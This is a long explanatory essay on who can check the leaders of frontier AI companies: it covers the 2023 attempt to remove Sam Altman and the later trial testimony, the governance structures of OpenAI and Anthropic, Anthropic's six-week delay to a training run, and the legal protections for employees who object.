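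Toner had already made further allegations on a podcast in 2024. She said Altman hadn't told the board that he owned OpenAI's Startup Fund, while claiming to have no financial interest in the company. She also said he had given the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures "on multiple occasions", so they couldn't judge how well the procedures worked. OpenAI replied that it was disappointed she kept returning to these issues (Meyer, 2024, *Sam Altman’s reputation gets dragged further into the mud*).

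McCauley testified that there had been repeated crises "stemming from Sam's behavior", and that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice (2026)). This was a bigger problem for them than for most boards, because they worked part-time, few people understood the company's technology, and they oversaw the company mainly by asking its chief executive.

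In October 2023, Toner published a paper that praised Anthropic and implicitly criticized OpenAI. Altman falsely told another director that McCauley wanted Toner off the board, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Sutskever thought it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish such a paper, and at one point he supported removing her from the board. Within weeks, he and Toner voted to remove Altman.

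The best-supported allegation concerns GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023. Murati testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided the model didn't need to go before the deployment safety board, an internal group that reviewed models before release. She checked with Kwon herself, and what he told her was "not the same thing", according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she said no. But she also called it a "misalignment" between the two men, which leaves some room for a misunderstanding.

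In an earlier lapse, Microsoft used a version of GPT-4 in India before the safety board had evaluated it. Rosie Campbell, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, testified that this model wasn't very dangerous but that the company needed to get into the habit of following its own procedures while the stakes were low.

### Altman's answer and the verdict

Altman rejects all of this. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he testified (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). When Musk's lawyer told him that Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had all testified that he had lied to or misled them, Altman replied that he wasn't aware of what they had said but didn't agree with it. He also denied that he had fostered a "toxic culture of lying" (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

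Some colleagues supported Altman. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, testified that Altman had been honest in all their direct dealings, according to a Reuters report on the verdict carried by The Standard. Bret Taylor, who has chaired the board since Altman's return, described Altman as forthright about his conflicts of interest. These accounts don't contradict the others, because Murati's complaint was that Altman told different people opposite things, and someone who heard only one version would have had no reason to doubt him.

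The witnesses against Altman had interests of their own. Murati and Sutskever have both founded AI companies since leaving OpenAI. But Sutskever still had a stake in OpenAI when he gave his deposition, and it had gained value since he left, so he had a financial reason to protect the company's reputation.

The court dismissed Musk's lawsuit without deciding whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, whether Altman had lied to the directors, or whether they were right to fire him. Musk had claimed that Altman and Brockman betrayed that purpose and enriched themselves, and he wanted Altman off the board. He used the firing as evidence for these claims, but whether it was justified wasn't one of them. On May 18, 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, a nine-person advisory jury found that Musk had missed the deadline to sue. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and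 dismissed his claims, according to the Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

### Five days in November

Sutskever and the three independent directors signed Altman's dismissal on Thursday, November 16, and announced it the next day. They said publicly that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. They named Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman. Brockman quit in protest the same day (Fortune (2023)).

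Murati had given evidence, unknown to the staff, that helped to bring about Altman's removal. Yet she pressed the directors for a fuller justification and testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Toner testified that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati would serve as interim chief only if the board could make its decision look legitimate, Toner said, although Murati was the person best placed to do that.

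OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Her answer had some logic, since the nonprofit existed to make AI benefit humanity, not to keep a company going, but it was a disastrous thing to tell people who were deciding whether to stay. Sutskever thought that losing the company would definitely not serve the mission at that point. He recalled that the board and Anthropic's leaders briefly discussed a merger that weekend. He was very unhappy about the idea, and practical obstacles ended the talks.

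On Sunday the directors stood by their decision and chose a new interim CEO, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Meanwhile, Satya Nadella of Microsoft offered to hire every OpenAI employee to work under Altman. More than 750 of them, the vast majority of the company, signed a letter threatening to accept. Murati's name came first, and Sutskever also signed.

The directors agreed on Tuesday to bring Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined him. Altman didn't get his board seat back at first, and Microsoft got a non-voting observer, as Altman and Taylor told the staff in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*.

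### Why people signed

At the trial, OpenAI's lawyers cited the letter as a sign of how much support Altman had. It probably was, but people signed for other reasons too. Campbell, the safety researcher, signed because she feared that without Altman the staff would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* quotes her as believing that his return was the best way for OpenAI to avoid disintegrating. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman only days before, gave much the same reason.

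An example with invented numbers shows how someone could think the dismissal was right and still sign. Suppose a researcher values OpenAI at 100 if it stays together without Altman and at 80 if he returns, and values working at Microsoft with all her colleagues at 20. Suppose also that signing brings Altman back, and that if she refuses, the company holds together with probability *p* and otherwise everyone moves to Microsoft. Refusing is then worth 100*p* + 20(1 − *p*), which is more than 80 only if *p* is above 75%. Once a few hundred colleagues have signed, nobody would put the chance that high. Each new signature lowers *p*, which gives the next person a stronger reason to sign.

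Money also mattered. When the board dismissed Altman, employees were expecting a chance to sell some of their shares, which would have been worth much less if the company fell apart. They had also heard more from Altman's side than from the board's. McCauley testified that the directors received reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". The directors had not shown employees any of their 52 pages of allegations.

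Nadella's offer meant that OpenAI's employees could threaten to leave together and keep their colleagues and their boss. In Hirschman's terms, they could use exit as a form of voice. Each of them had little to lose by leaving, so the directors had to take the threat seriously.

### The WilmerHale review

The new board appointed Taylor and Summers to oversee an investigation, and they hired the law firm WilmerHale. It interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024, *Review completed & Altman, Brockman to continue to lead OpenAI*, but not the full report. According to OpenAI's summary, the investigators found that:

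- The old board dismissed Altman because it had lost trust in him. Its public statement described its reasons accurately.
- Concerns about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors and customers were not the cause.
- The directors acted in a hurry, gave key stakeholders no notice, made no full inquiry and didn't let Altman respond to their concerns. They didn't expect to destabilize the company.
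- They had the discretion to dismiss him, but his conduct "did not mandate removal".

The last finding is weaker than it sounds, because it would be true even if the board had made an excellent decision. Hardly any conduct short of a serious crime obliges a board to dismiss a chief executive, so most dismissals are permitted but not required. Taylor also told reporters that the review had concluded the old board acted in good faith, according to OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

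OpenAI has cited the finding about safety in response to Toner, but the finding is compatible with her account. A director can lose trust in a chief executive partly because of what he told her about safety reviews, without believing that any product was dangerous. Without the full report, outsiders can't tell how WilmerHale treated the GPT-4 Turbo episode or whether it thought Altman had lied. The people who published the summary had good reason to want the matter closed. Zilis testified that nothing had concerned her more than the failure to tell the public what really happened.

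Altman rejoined the board when the review ended, along with three new directors from outside the company. OpenAI also strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and opened an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers. By February 2025 the board had ten members, judging by the addressees of a takeover offer from Toberoff (2025), a lawyer for a group including Musk's xAI. A repeat of 2023 would therefore take six votes, two more than it took then. Campbell had worried that the directors who joined after Altman's return didn't have "the same kind of safety experience" as the people they replaced. Murati testified that her problems with Altman continued after he came back, including slow decisions and a habit of telling people what they wanted to hear.

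### Why the dismissal failed

One reading is that the directors did their job. Two senior executives told them the chief executive was deceiving people, they had themselves caught him withholding information, and a nonprofit board can't oversee much if it can't believe its chief executive. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, testified that such a board may properly dismiss a chief executive who isn't advancing the mission. On this view, the directors lost because staff and investors had other priorities. The trial made this reading more credible than it looked in 2023, because Murati repeated her main complaints under oath.

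Critics of the board can point out that it voted without that testimony. It had a memo based largely on one person's screenshots. Sutskever now calls the process "rushed" and blames the board's inexperience. He had suggested in the memo that the directors talk to particular colleagues, but he doesn't know whether they did.

The directors had some reason not to ask around, since someone might have told Altman. The questions about Sutskever's memo covered six colleagues who might have confirmed or corrected it. If each had a 10% chance of tipping Altman off, the chance that at least one would have done so is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. That was a serious risk if Sutskever was right about what Altman would do next. But the directors could have asked Kwon alone about GPT-4 Turbo, at a much smaller risk, and had a second firsthand account of their best example.

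Secrecy also can't explain why the directors never gave employees a single concrete example of the behavior they had dismissed Altman for, even after Friday, when he knew everything he needed to know. They might have been protecting Murati or worrying about being sued. In their letter, the employees attacked the board's process, which Murati testified couldn't be trusted and "wasn't transparent".

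A more pessimistic view is that a better process would have made no difference. The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and no court or shareholder overturned their decision. But if they had refused to resign, they would have been governing a company with almost no staff. Landier, Sraer and Thesmar argued that subordinates can restrain a chief executive because he needs their effort. OpenAI's board needed the staff's effort too, and the staff sided with Altman. Even after a careful six-month inquiry, employees could still have had an offer like Microsoft's, and they would still have had shares to sell. Researchers can still leave OpenAI, although it has since changed its structure.

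This view probably explains why the directors gave in so quickly, but it doesn't show that they were bound to lose. Campbell and Sutskever signed the letter because they thought the company was collapsing, and neither seems to have been devoted to Altman. People like them might have waited if they had expected their colleagues to wait. Murati, who had supplied most of the evidence, was listed first on the letter. Before signing anything, the directors could have asked her whether she was willing to tell the staff what she had told the board.

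## Do the unusual structures of frontier AI developers give objections more force?

Since Altman's dismissal failed in 2023, OpenAI has rebuilt its structure, and Anthropic has listed its shares with an unusual structure of its own. A structure helps an objector only if somebody in it can stop a decision, hears about the problem in time, and doesn't owe their seat to the person they would be stopping. In late 2026 the main developers compare like this:

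| Developer | Who can stop the chief executive | Where they get their information | Who can remove them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The company's board, the foundation above it, and the foundation's safety committee | Company staff, plus a committee chair who can attend company board meetings | The foundation's board, which fills its own seats |
| Anthropic | The board | Mostly management | A trust for four of the seven seats, the co-founders for three |
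| Google DeepMind | Google's chief executive and Alphabet's board | DeepMind's leaders and internal councils | Alphabet's two founders, who hold most of the votes |
| Meta | The board, in theory | Management | Mark Zuckerberg |
| xAI | The board of SpaceX, its owner, in theory | Management | Elon Musk |

### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit that controlled it became the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation received about 26% of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft, along with the right to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, could have fought the change in court. Both let it go ahead in return for written undertakings. Four of these matter to someone with a warning:

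- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must disregard shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation. It can order the company to fix a problem or hold back a model, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not the company's. He can attend the company's board meetings and see its safety information.
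- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors had to be people who weren't also directors of the company.

The first undertaking gives people who think a release is dangerous less reason to argue, as they usually would, that it is expensive, because calling something a safety problem changes what OpenAI's directors may legally consider. It doesn't strengthen a finance chief's objection that a computing contract is too big.

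The same people hold most of the seats on both boards, which is the structure's weak point. When the change took effect, Kolter was the only foundation director who wasn't also on the company's board. If the company's directors approved something reckless, most of the people with the power to remove them would be those same directors. Two directors who sit only on the foundation's board can raise an objection that nobody on the company's board wanted to hear, but they can't outvote the others.

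The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI employees, sits below the boards. Under the April 2025 version of the company's *Preparedness Framework*, its rules for dangerous capabilities, the group reviews the evidence on a new model and advises whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's leaders choose its members and can reject its advice, and the board's committee oversees the process. That version also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. An employee's objection to a model could therefore be correct and still fail because of a competitor's release.

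The Associated Press asked Kolter in November 2025 whether his committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one. He declined to say, because its proceedings are confidential. The committee can stop a release only if it knows about it. Murati's testimony about GPT-4 Turbo concerned a claim that the model didn't need review at all, and in a case like that the committee couldn't use its veto unless someone else told it about the release. Kolter's right to attend company board meetings helps, although a product decision may never come up there.

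### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust uses a single special share to elect four of the company's seven directors, and it can also remove them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, describes the trust as an independent body of trustees with no financial interest in the company. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), the trustees choose their own successors by majority vote and serve one-year terms, which they can renew indefinitely.

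Lichtenberg lists four trustees: Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, the head of a national-security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. A fifth seat was empty. The trust does well on independence from management, because no trustee needs Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to keep the position. But none of the four made a career in AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), a critic who reads the prospectus closely in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

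*Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes an opaque trust that can stop company decisions. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, according to the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Both can be right. A trustee who thinks the next model is dangerous can advise the company against it, but the trust can stop it only if enough directors agree.

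For much of 2026, directors elected by the trust did not hold a majority on Anthropic's board. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026), an anonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, worked out who held each seat in early October. The trust had elected Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; his sister Daniela, its president and the board's chair; and the investor Yasmin Razavi. The seventh seat, which was the trust's to fill, had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. Amodei broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest.

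The trust had the right to choose a majority of the directors but had chosen only half of those sitting, and Amodei could decide a tied vote. Narasimhan had joined in April, so all four of the trust's seats had been filled for only weeks.

Suppose the other three votes always go Amodei's way. Even with a full board, the trust's four directors could then outvote him only if they all opposed him. If each has an 80% chance of opposing a particular plan and they decide independently, the chance that all four oppose it is 0.8⁴, or 41%. If one of their seats is empty, the chance of outvoting him is zero. In practice, directors talk to each other, which could make them more or less likely to vote together, and Razavi might not always support him.

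Anthropic has to tell the trust in advance about certain actions, and loops gives the examples of transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares. This notice is valuable because it doesn't depend on an executive's goodwill, though neither example concerns the training or release of a model. As of October, Anthropic had not published the agreement that governs the trust, or a voting agreement that might limit which directors the trust can choose, so outsiders couldn't be sure how free the trustees were.

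### Founders and employees with votes

The co-founders' share carries 50.1% of the general vote, enough to decide the other three board seats. Public shareholders generally can't change the outcome of any vote. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* cited two unnamed people who said the arrangement was meant to help protect the company's leaders from outside shareholder pressure.

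According to Lichtenberg, a majority of the seven co-founders decides how to vote the share, and if there is no majority, it follows the split among ordinary shareholders. Four co-founders could therefore outvote Amodei, and a deadlock would leave the decision to the public. That gives a co-founder's objection much more formal weight than anyone else's in the company. The share disappears once the number of co-founders remaining has been below three for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date.

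Employees other than the co-founders receive another class of share, which carries votes on a few matters but no claim on profits. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. OpenAI's staff needed job offers from Microsoft and a protest letter to defeat their board in 2023. Anthropic's charter gives its staff some of that power, so a trustee who wanted Amodei gone would know from the start that they had to persuade the employees. This should strengthen an objection from an employee whose colleagues agree with her, but it weakens the trustees if they think management and staff are both wrong.

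Warnings about money have a more conventional route. Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" because one group controls most of the votes. Such a company doesn't need a majority of independent directors, but it still needs an independent audit committee. As a listed company, Anthropic also has to publish accounts every quarter, so a finance chief who thinks a contract is unaffordable can point to the figures investors will soon see.

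Warnings about harm come under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for developing more dangerous models. The October 2024 version promised employees an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy and protection from retaliation. If a report concerned the officer in charge of the policy, it could go to members of the board, who were also to receive regular reports of serious breaches. These provisions help employees report broken rules but are of little use to someone who thinks the rules are too weak. This limitation became more important in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its promise that, whatever competitors did, it would hold back any model whose safeguards fell short. An employee who thinks training such a model is a bad idea might now have no breach to report.

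### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and has no board that can refuse Alphabet. DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council and its AGI Safety Council, which co-founder Shane Legg leads, review projects and plans for dangerous capabilities. Both councils consist of insiders. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, answers to Sundar Pichai at Google. Larry Page and Sergey Brin still hold just over half of Alphabet's votes.

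When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders got it to promise an ethics board, but Google never announced who was on it. The founders then spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, partly because they didn't think a single corporation should control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had turned them down. Google kept the final say, even though the founders were among the most valuable experts it employed.

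At Meta, Zuckerberg is chief executive, chairs the board and holds about 60% of the votes, so he can replace any director who refuses him. Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, argued publicly that large language models would never lead to human-level AI. Zuckerberg spent heavily on them anyway, and LeCun left in late 2025 to start a company. The progress of language models since then is mostly evidence against LeCun's view, though it doesn't show that Meta spent its money well.

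Musk founded xAI as a public benefit corporation in Nevada. It gave up that status in 2024, and SpaceX, his rocket company, bought it in February 2026. Musk runs SpaceX and controls most of its votes, so he can replace its directors. Those directors now oversee xAI's chatbot, Grok, as well as rockets and satellites.

Founder control has one advantage for an objector, who has to convince only one person. If a researcher persuades Zuckerberg to cancel a model, it is cancelled, whatever the shareholders think. At OpenAI, the researcher might persuade Altman and then have to hope that the investors didn't mind. Founder control is a poor safeguard, though, because it works only when the founder is open to persuasion.

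### Who gains from going faster

A company's suppliers, who want to be paid, and its investors, who want the shares to rise, are usually different firms, but some firms are both to Anthropic. According to Zinner, Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers it financing to help pay the rent, and bought about $1 billion of its stock in November. Seven technology companies bought shares privately alongside the listing, and five of them already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. One of these five, Google, owned 13.4% after the sale and also competes with Anthropic.

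Google and Broadcom hold shares that carry no general vote, so they can't vote out a cautious director. Their contracts matter more, because they set conditions for when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it doesn't pay rent. Zinner notes that there is no sign a supplier has used these rights to press Anthropic for anything. But someone who proposes slowing down has to explain how Anthropic will meet its obligations to firms that are also its lenders and owners.

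Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) reported in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* that the October filing showed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. According to Zinner, the final prospectus put Anthropic's total commitments at about $900 billion. That is more than the $750 billion reported for OpenAI, though Anthropic has much longer to pay. About $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026, or $1.36 billion a week and $8.2 billion over six weeks. Delaying one training run by six weeks costs far less than $8.2 billion, because the same chips can serve customers or run experiments in the meantime, but the payments are still due on schedule.

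Staff wealth is a more personal reason to keep going. Each co-founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth $19.9 billion at the $83 offering price and about $28.9 billion by early December, when the shares were up 45%. A 5% fall from that level would cost each of them $1.4 billion on paper. They have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, which reduces the personal loss to about $290 million. The rest would reduce what they can give to the causes they mean to support, and someone who cares about those causes may feel that loss just as keenly. Ordinary employees own far less, but for many of them the shares are presumably most of their wealth.

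Competition between companies may also limit what an internal objection can achieve. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement from July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies said each company was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down by itself. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing the whole industry. Ilya Sutskever, who now runs a rival to OpenAI, was among the signatories. These are the people best placed to object inside their companies, but they appealed to the government, perhaps because they had concluded that convincing one chief executive would only move the work to another company.

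Directors generally depend on insiders for technical knowledge, but at a frontier developer the insiders who understand the models best usually own shares in the company. Anthropic's trustees, who have no financial interest in the company, have to learn about the models from those people. The ideal objector would have technical knowledge and no financial stake, but these structures include hardly anyone like that.

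### Anthropic delays a training run

On November 30, 2026, eleven days after the listing, Amodei published an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wrote that the company wanted to better secure the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, and to better align the model, so that it behaves as its makers intend. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

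Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that models AI progress, estimated a much smaller effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reported that the 42-day delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of its length, and added that the model probably underestimates this slightly. Anthropic's research continues while the run waits, so by January it should have better methods that make up much of the lost time.

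Amodei was describing how much the delay hurts Anthropic against its rivals, while the forecasters were estimating how much later dangerous AI arrives. Both can be right, because a delay can set one company back a lot and barely change when dangerous AI arrives. The forecast also leaves out the main purpose of the six weeks, which was to make the model's weights harder to steal. That would be a gain even if dangerous capabilities arrived on the same day as before.

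Amodei also committed Anthropic, as an experiment, to waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to do research on better models. This could matter more, because the wait recurs. If a developer goes through ten models, and its research runs 20% slower during each wait because it has to use the previous model, it loses 10 × 14 × 0.2 = 28 days. Lifland estimates that a two-week wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and estimated that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and that the 60-day wait Amodei wants the law to require would delay it by 126 days. In an essay in September, Amodei had hoped that slowing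 down might provide an extra year or two.

### Was it the structure or the chief executive?

Most of the evidence suggests that the delay was the chief executive's decision. Amodei wrote that Anthropic acted "proactively", and nothing in his announcement suggests that a trustee, a director or an employee forced the delay on him. He needed nobody's permission, since a chief executive can normally postpone a project without a board vote. Anthropic had already dropped the promise to hold back alone when it rewrote its scaling policy. In October, Mowshowitz had interpreted the prospectus to mean that Anthropic wouldn't slow down by itself beyond accepting outside evaluators, but it did so a month later. If the company's structure had required the delay, that requirement would have appeared in the prospectus.

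The structure may have made his choice easier. Shareholders can't replace him because of the founders' share and the trust, so he could announce a delay in the second week of trading without risking his job. But Anthropic's stock rose on the news, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, so this protection was never tested. Nolan also notes that the company faced growing criticism from AI safety researchers who had once been its closest allies. The delay might therefore be a response to dissent after all, either from outside the company or from employees who agreed with the critics. That dissent would have worked through reputation and recruitment instead of through the board.

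Amodei's own defense of Anthropic relies on that route. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him arguing that the company can set an example and use market pressure to spread it. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then take more interest in the practice. He also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. If he is right, an employee who cares about safety has some power wherever she works, because employers compete for her. Mowshowitz replies that candidates know what Anthropic likes to hear, and that the company sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice and sometimes doesn't. He also thinks Anthropic's example draws others into the race.

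A better argument for the trust itself is that it keeps a permanent majority of board seats away from anyone who profits from the company. Ordinary shareholders would choose directors to increase their returns and founders would choose loyal ones, but the trustees can pick someone who will listen to an unwelcome warning, and can do so before a crisis, when that is most useful. Four such directors could dismiss Amodei and the founders couldn't stop the vote, though the directors would then have to win over the employees.

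Critics answer that the same share that lets the founders slow down against shareholders' wishes also lets them speed up, and then only the trust's directors could restrain them. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't get AI to improve AI. A director who opposed that plan would be opposing the business as the company has described it to investors. Lifland supports letting the government block training and releases, despite the problems this would bring, because he trusts it more than he trusts companies to weigh the risks of their own work.

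There is no public record of Anthropic's trust removing a director over safety, or of OpenAI's committee blocking a release. These powers may deter risky plans without being used, as some Chinese boards seem to have done, or they may have no effect. Outsiders can't tell which is true at OpenAI, because the committee's work is confidential. There is a little more evidence about Anthropic. Its trust needs to be able to win a vote to deter anyone, and in October it was one director short of a majority. Five months is a long time to leave that seat open if the majority is supposed to be the main safeguard. The trustees may have been looking for an unusually good candidate, or they may not have expected to need the vote.

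Amodei himself wanted the delay, so it can't show whether these structures give objections more force. A harder test would be a chief executive who is determined to begin a training run in November when the security team says it won't be ready until January. At Anthropic, the team's warning would have to reach at least four directors, three of whom might have heard about the run only from the chief executive. At OpenAI, it could go to Kolter, whose committee has a clear power over releases, but the company would usually have trained the model by the time a release was considered.

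## What protects employees who object, and what has happened to those who did?

A security team that asks to delay a training run until January may annoy the person who can fire its members. In most of the United States, an employer can dismiss someone for any reason the law doesn't forbid, so employees who object depend on the exceptions. Congress wrote the main ones with financial fraud in mind, and California has added one for AI.

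### Reporting fraud

In 2001 Sherron Watkins, a vice president at the energy company Enron, warned its chairman that the company might collapse in a wave of accounting scandals. Enron asked its lawyers about the risks of dismissing her, and they replied that Texas law didn't protect corporate whistleblowers. The company went bankrupt within months, and Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act the next year.

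The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the audit committee of every listed company to set up a way to receive complaints about accounting and auditing, including anonymous ones from employees. It also forbids listed companies to retaliate against an employee who reports what she reasonably believes is securities fraud, certain other frauds or a breach of Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules. She is protected even if she tells only her supervisor. In *Murray v. UBS* (2024), the Supreme Court held that she needn't prove her employer meant to punish her, only that her report contributed to its action against her.

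Anthropic has had these duties since its listing, but they mostly don't apply to OpenAI, which is still private. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also covers private companies, and it rewards people whose information leads to large SEC penalties. But its ban on retaliation protects only people who have reported to the SEC, according to *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) by AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers. An employee who only tells her boss that investors are being misled has to rely on state law. California's law is fairly strong because it protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking to a supervisor.

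An SEC rule also forbids anyone to impede people from contacting the agency about a possible violation, for example by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule covers private companies too. In 2023 the SEC fined one, Monolith Resources, $225,000 because its exit agreements made employees give up their right to a whistleblower reward.

### Reporting a dangerous model

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects some employees who report that AI could cause a catastrophe. The law applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ computing operations (Kodama and Chen, *Frontier AI safety regulations*, 2026). Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have extra duties.

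The protection is narrower than it first sounds:

- It covers employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a worried salesperson may not qualify.
- The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as an AI-assisted biological attack.
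- She can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, her boss, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. Journalists and outside researchers aren't on the list.

The larger developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report and send the person who reported monthly updates. At least once a quarter, they must pass the reports and their responses to the company's officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. No American law does more to get a researcher's warning past her managers, but SB 53 doesn't require the directors to agree with it.

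The European Union's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and it can protect someone who goes to the press. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists the conditions for this protection for the company's European staff. They must have already reported the problem without getting appropriate action in time, or reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger or that going to the authorities would lead to retaliation or destroyed evidence.

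Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees across the United States who report that a company broke federal law in its AI work or failed to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger. Companies couldn't make employees sign the protection away. Congress had not passed the bill when AIWI reviewed the law in late January 2026.

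### Objections that no law covers

Here is roughly how an employee at a large California developer stands if she tells only her boss:

| What she says | Does the law protect her? |
|---|---|
| The data-center contract is too big | No |
| We're asking investors to pay too much | No |
| We told investors the contract was affordable, and our own forecast shows it isn't | Usually, as a report of possible fraud |
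| This release breaks the safety rules we published | Yes, if safety is part of her job |
| This model could help someone kill thousands of people | Yes, if safety is part of her job and she has good grounds |
| This product will make some lonely people lonelier | Probably not |

The first two objections are disagreements about business judgment, and they include most of what finance chiefs are hired to say. A company can lawfully dismiss a finance chief for opposing a contract that later ruins the company, but she gains protection if the chief executive tells investors something false.

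The fourth objection is protected because SB 53 requires the larger developers to follow their published safety rules. The protection therefore covers less when a developer weakens those rules, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

These legal distinctions give employees a reason to present a disagreement as an accusation, because "I think we're deceiving investors" is protected and "I think this is too expensive" is not. But the accusation will bring in lawyers, and a boss who might have listened to a complaint about cost becomes a potential defendant.

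### OpenAI's exit agreements and the right to warn

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize it, and that people who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade signers to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth.

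Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that the clause should never have been in its documents. He said he hadn't known about it and was embarrassed. OpenAI wrote to former employees that it wouldn't cancel their shares or enforce their promises not to criticize the company. According to NDTV, OpenAI's letter to lawmakers made an exception for cases where the company had made the same promise in return.

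Senators had also asked OpenAI about its policies against retaliation and its power to exclude critics from sales of its shares, in a letter that Senator Schatz's office published. On the share sales, OpenAI repeated that it wouldn't cancel anyone's shares, which didn't answer the question. Employees of a private company can seldom sell their shares except at these events, so exclusion could hurt them nearly as much as cancellation. However, CNBC had reported a month earlier that OpenAI would let current and former employees take part on equal terms.

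Anthropic had a similar but smaller problem. That summer, one of its co-founders acknowledged that some past exit agreements had included promises not to criticize Anthropic, and said the company wouldn't enforce them against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns.

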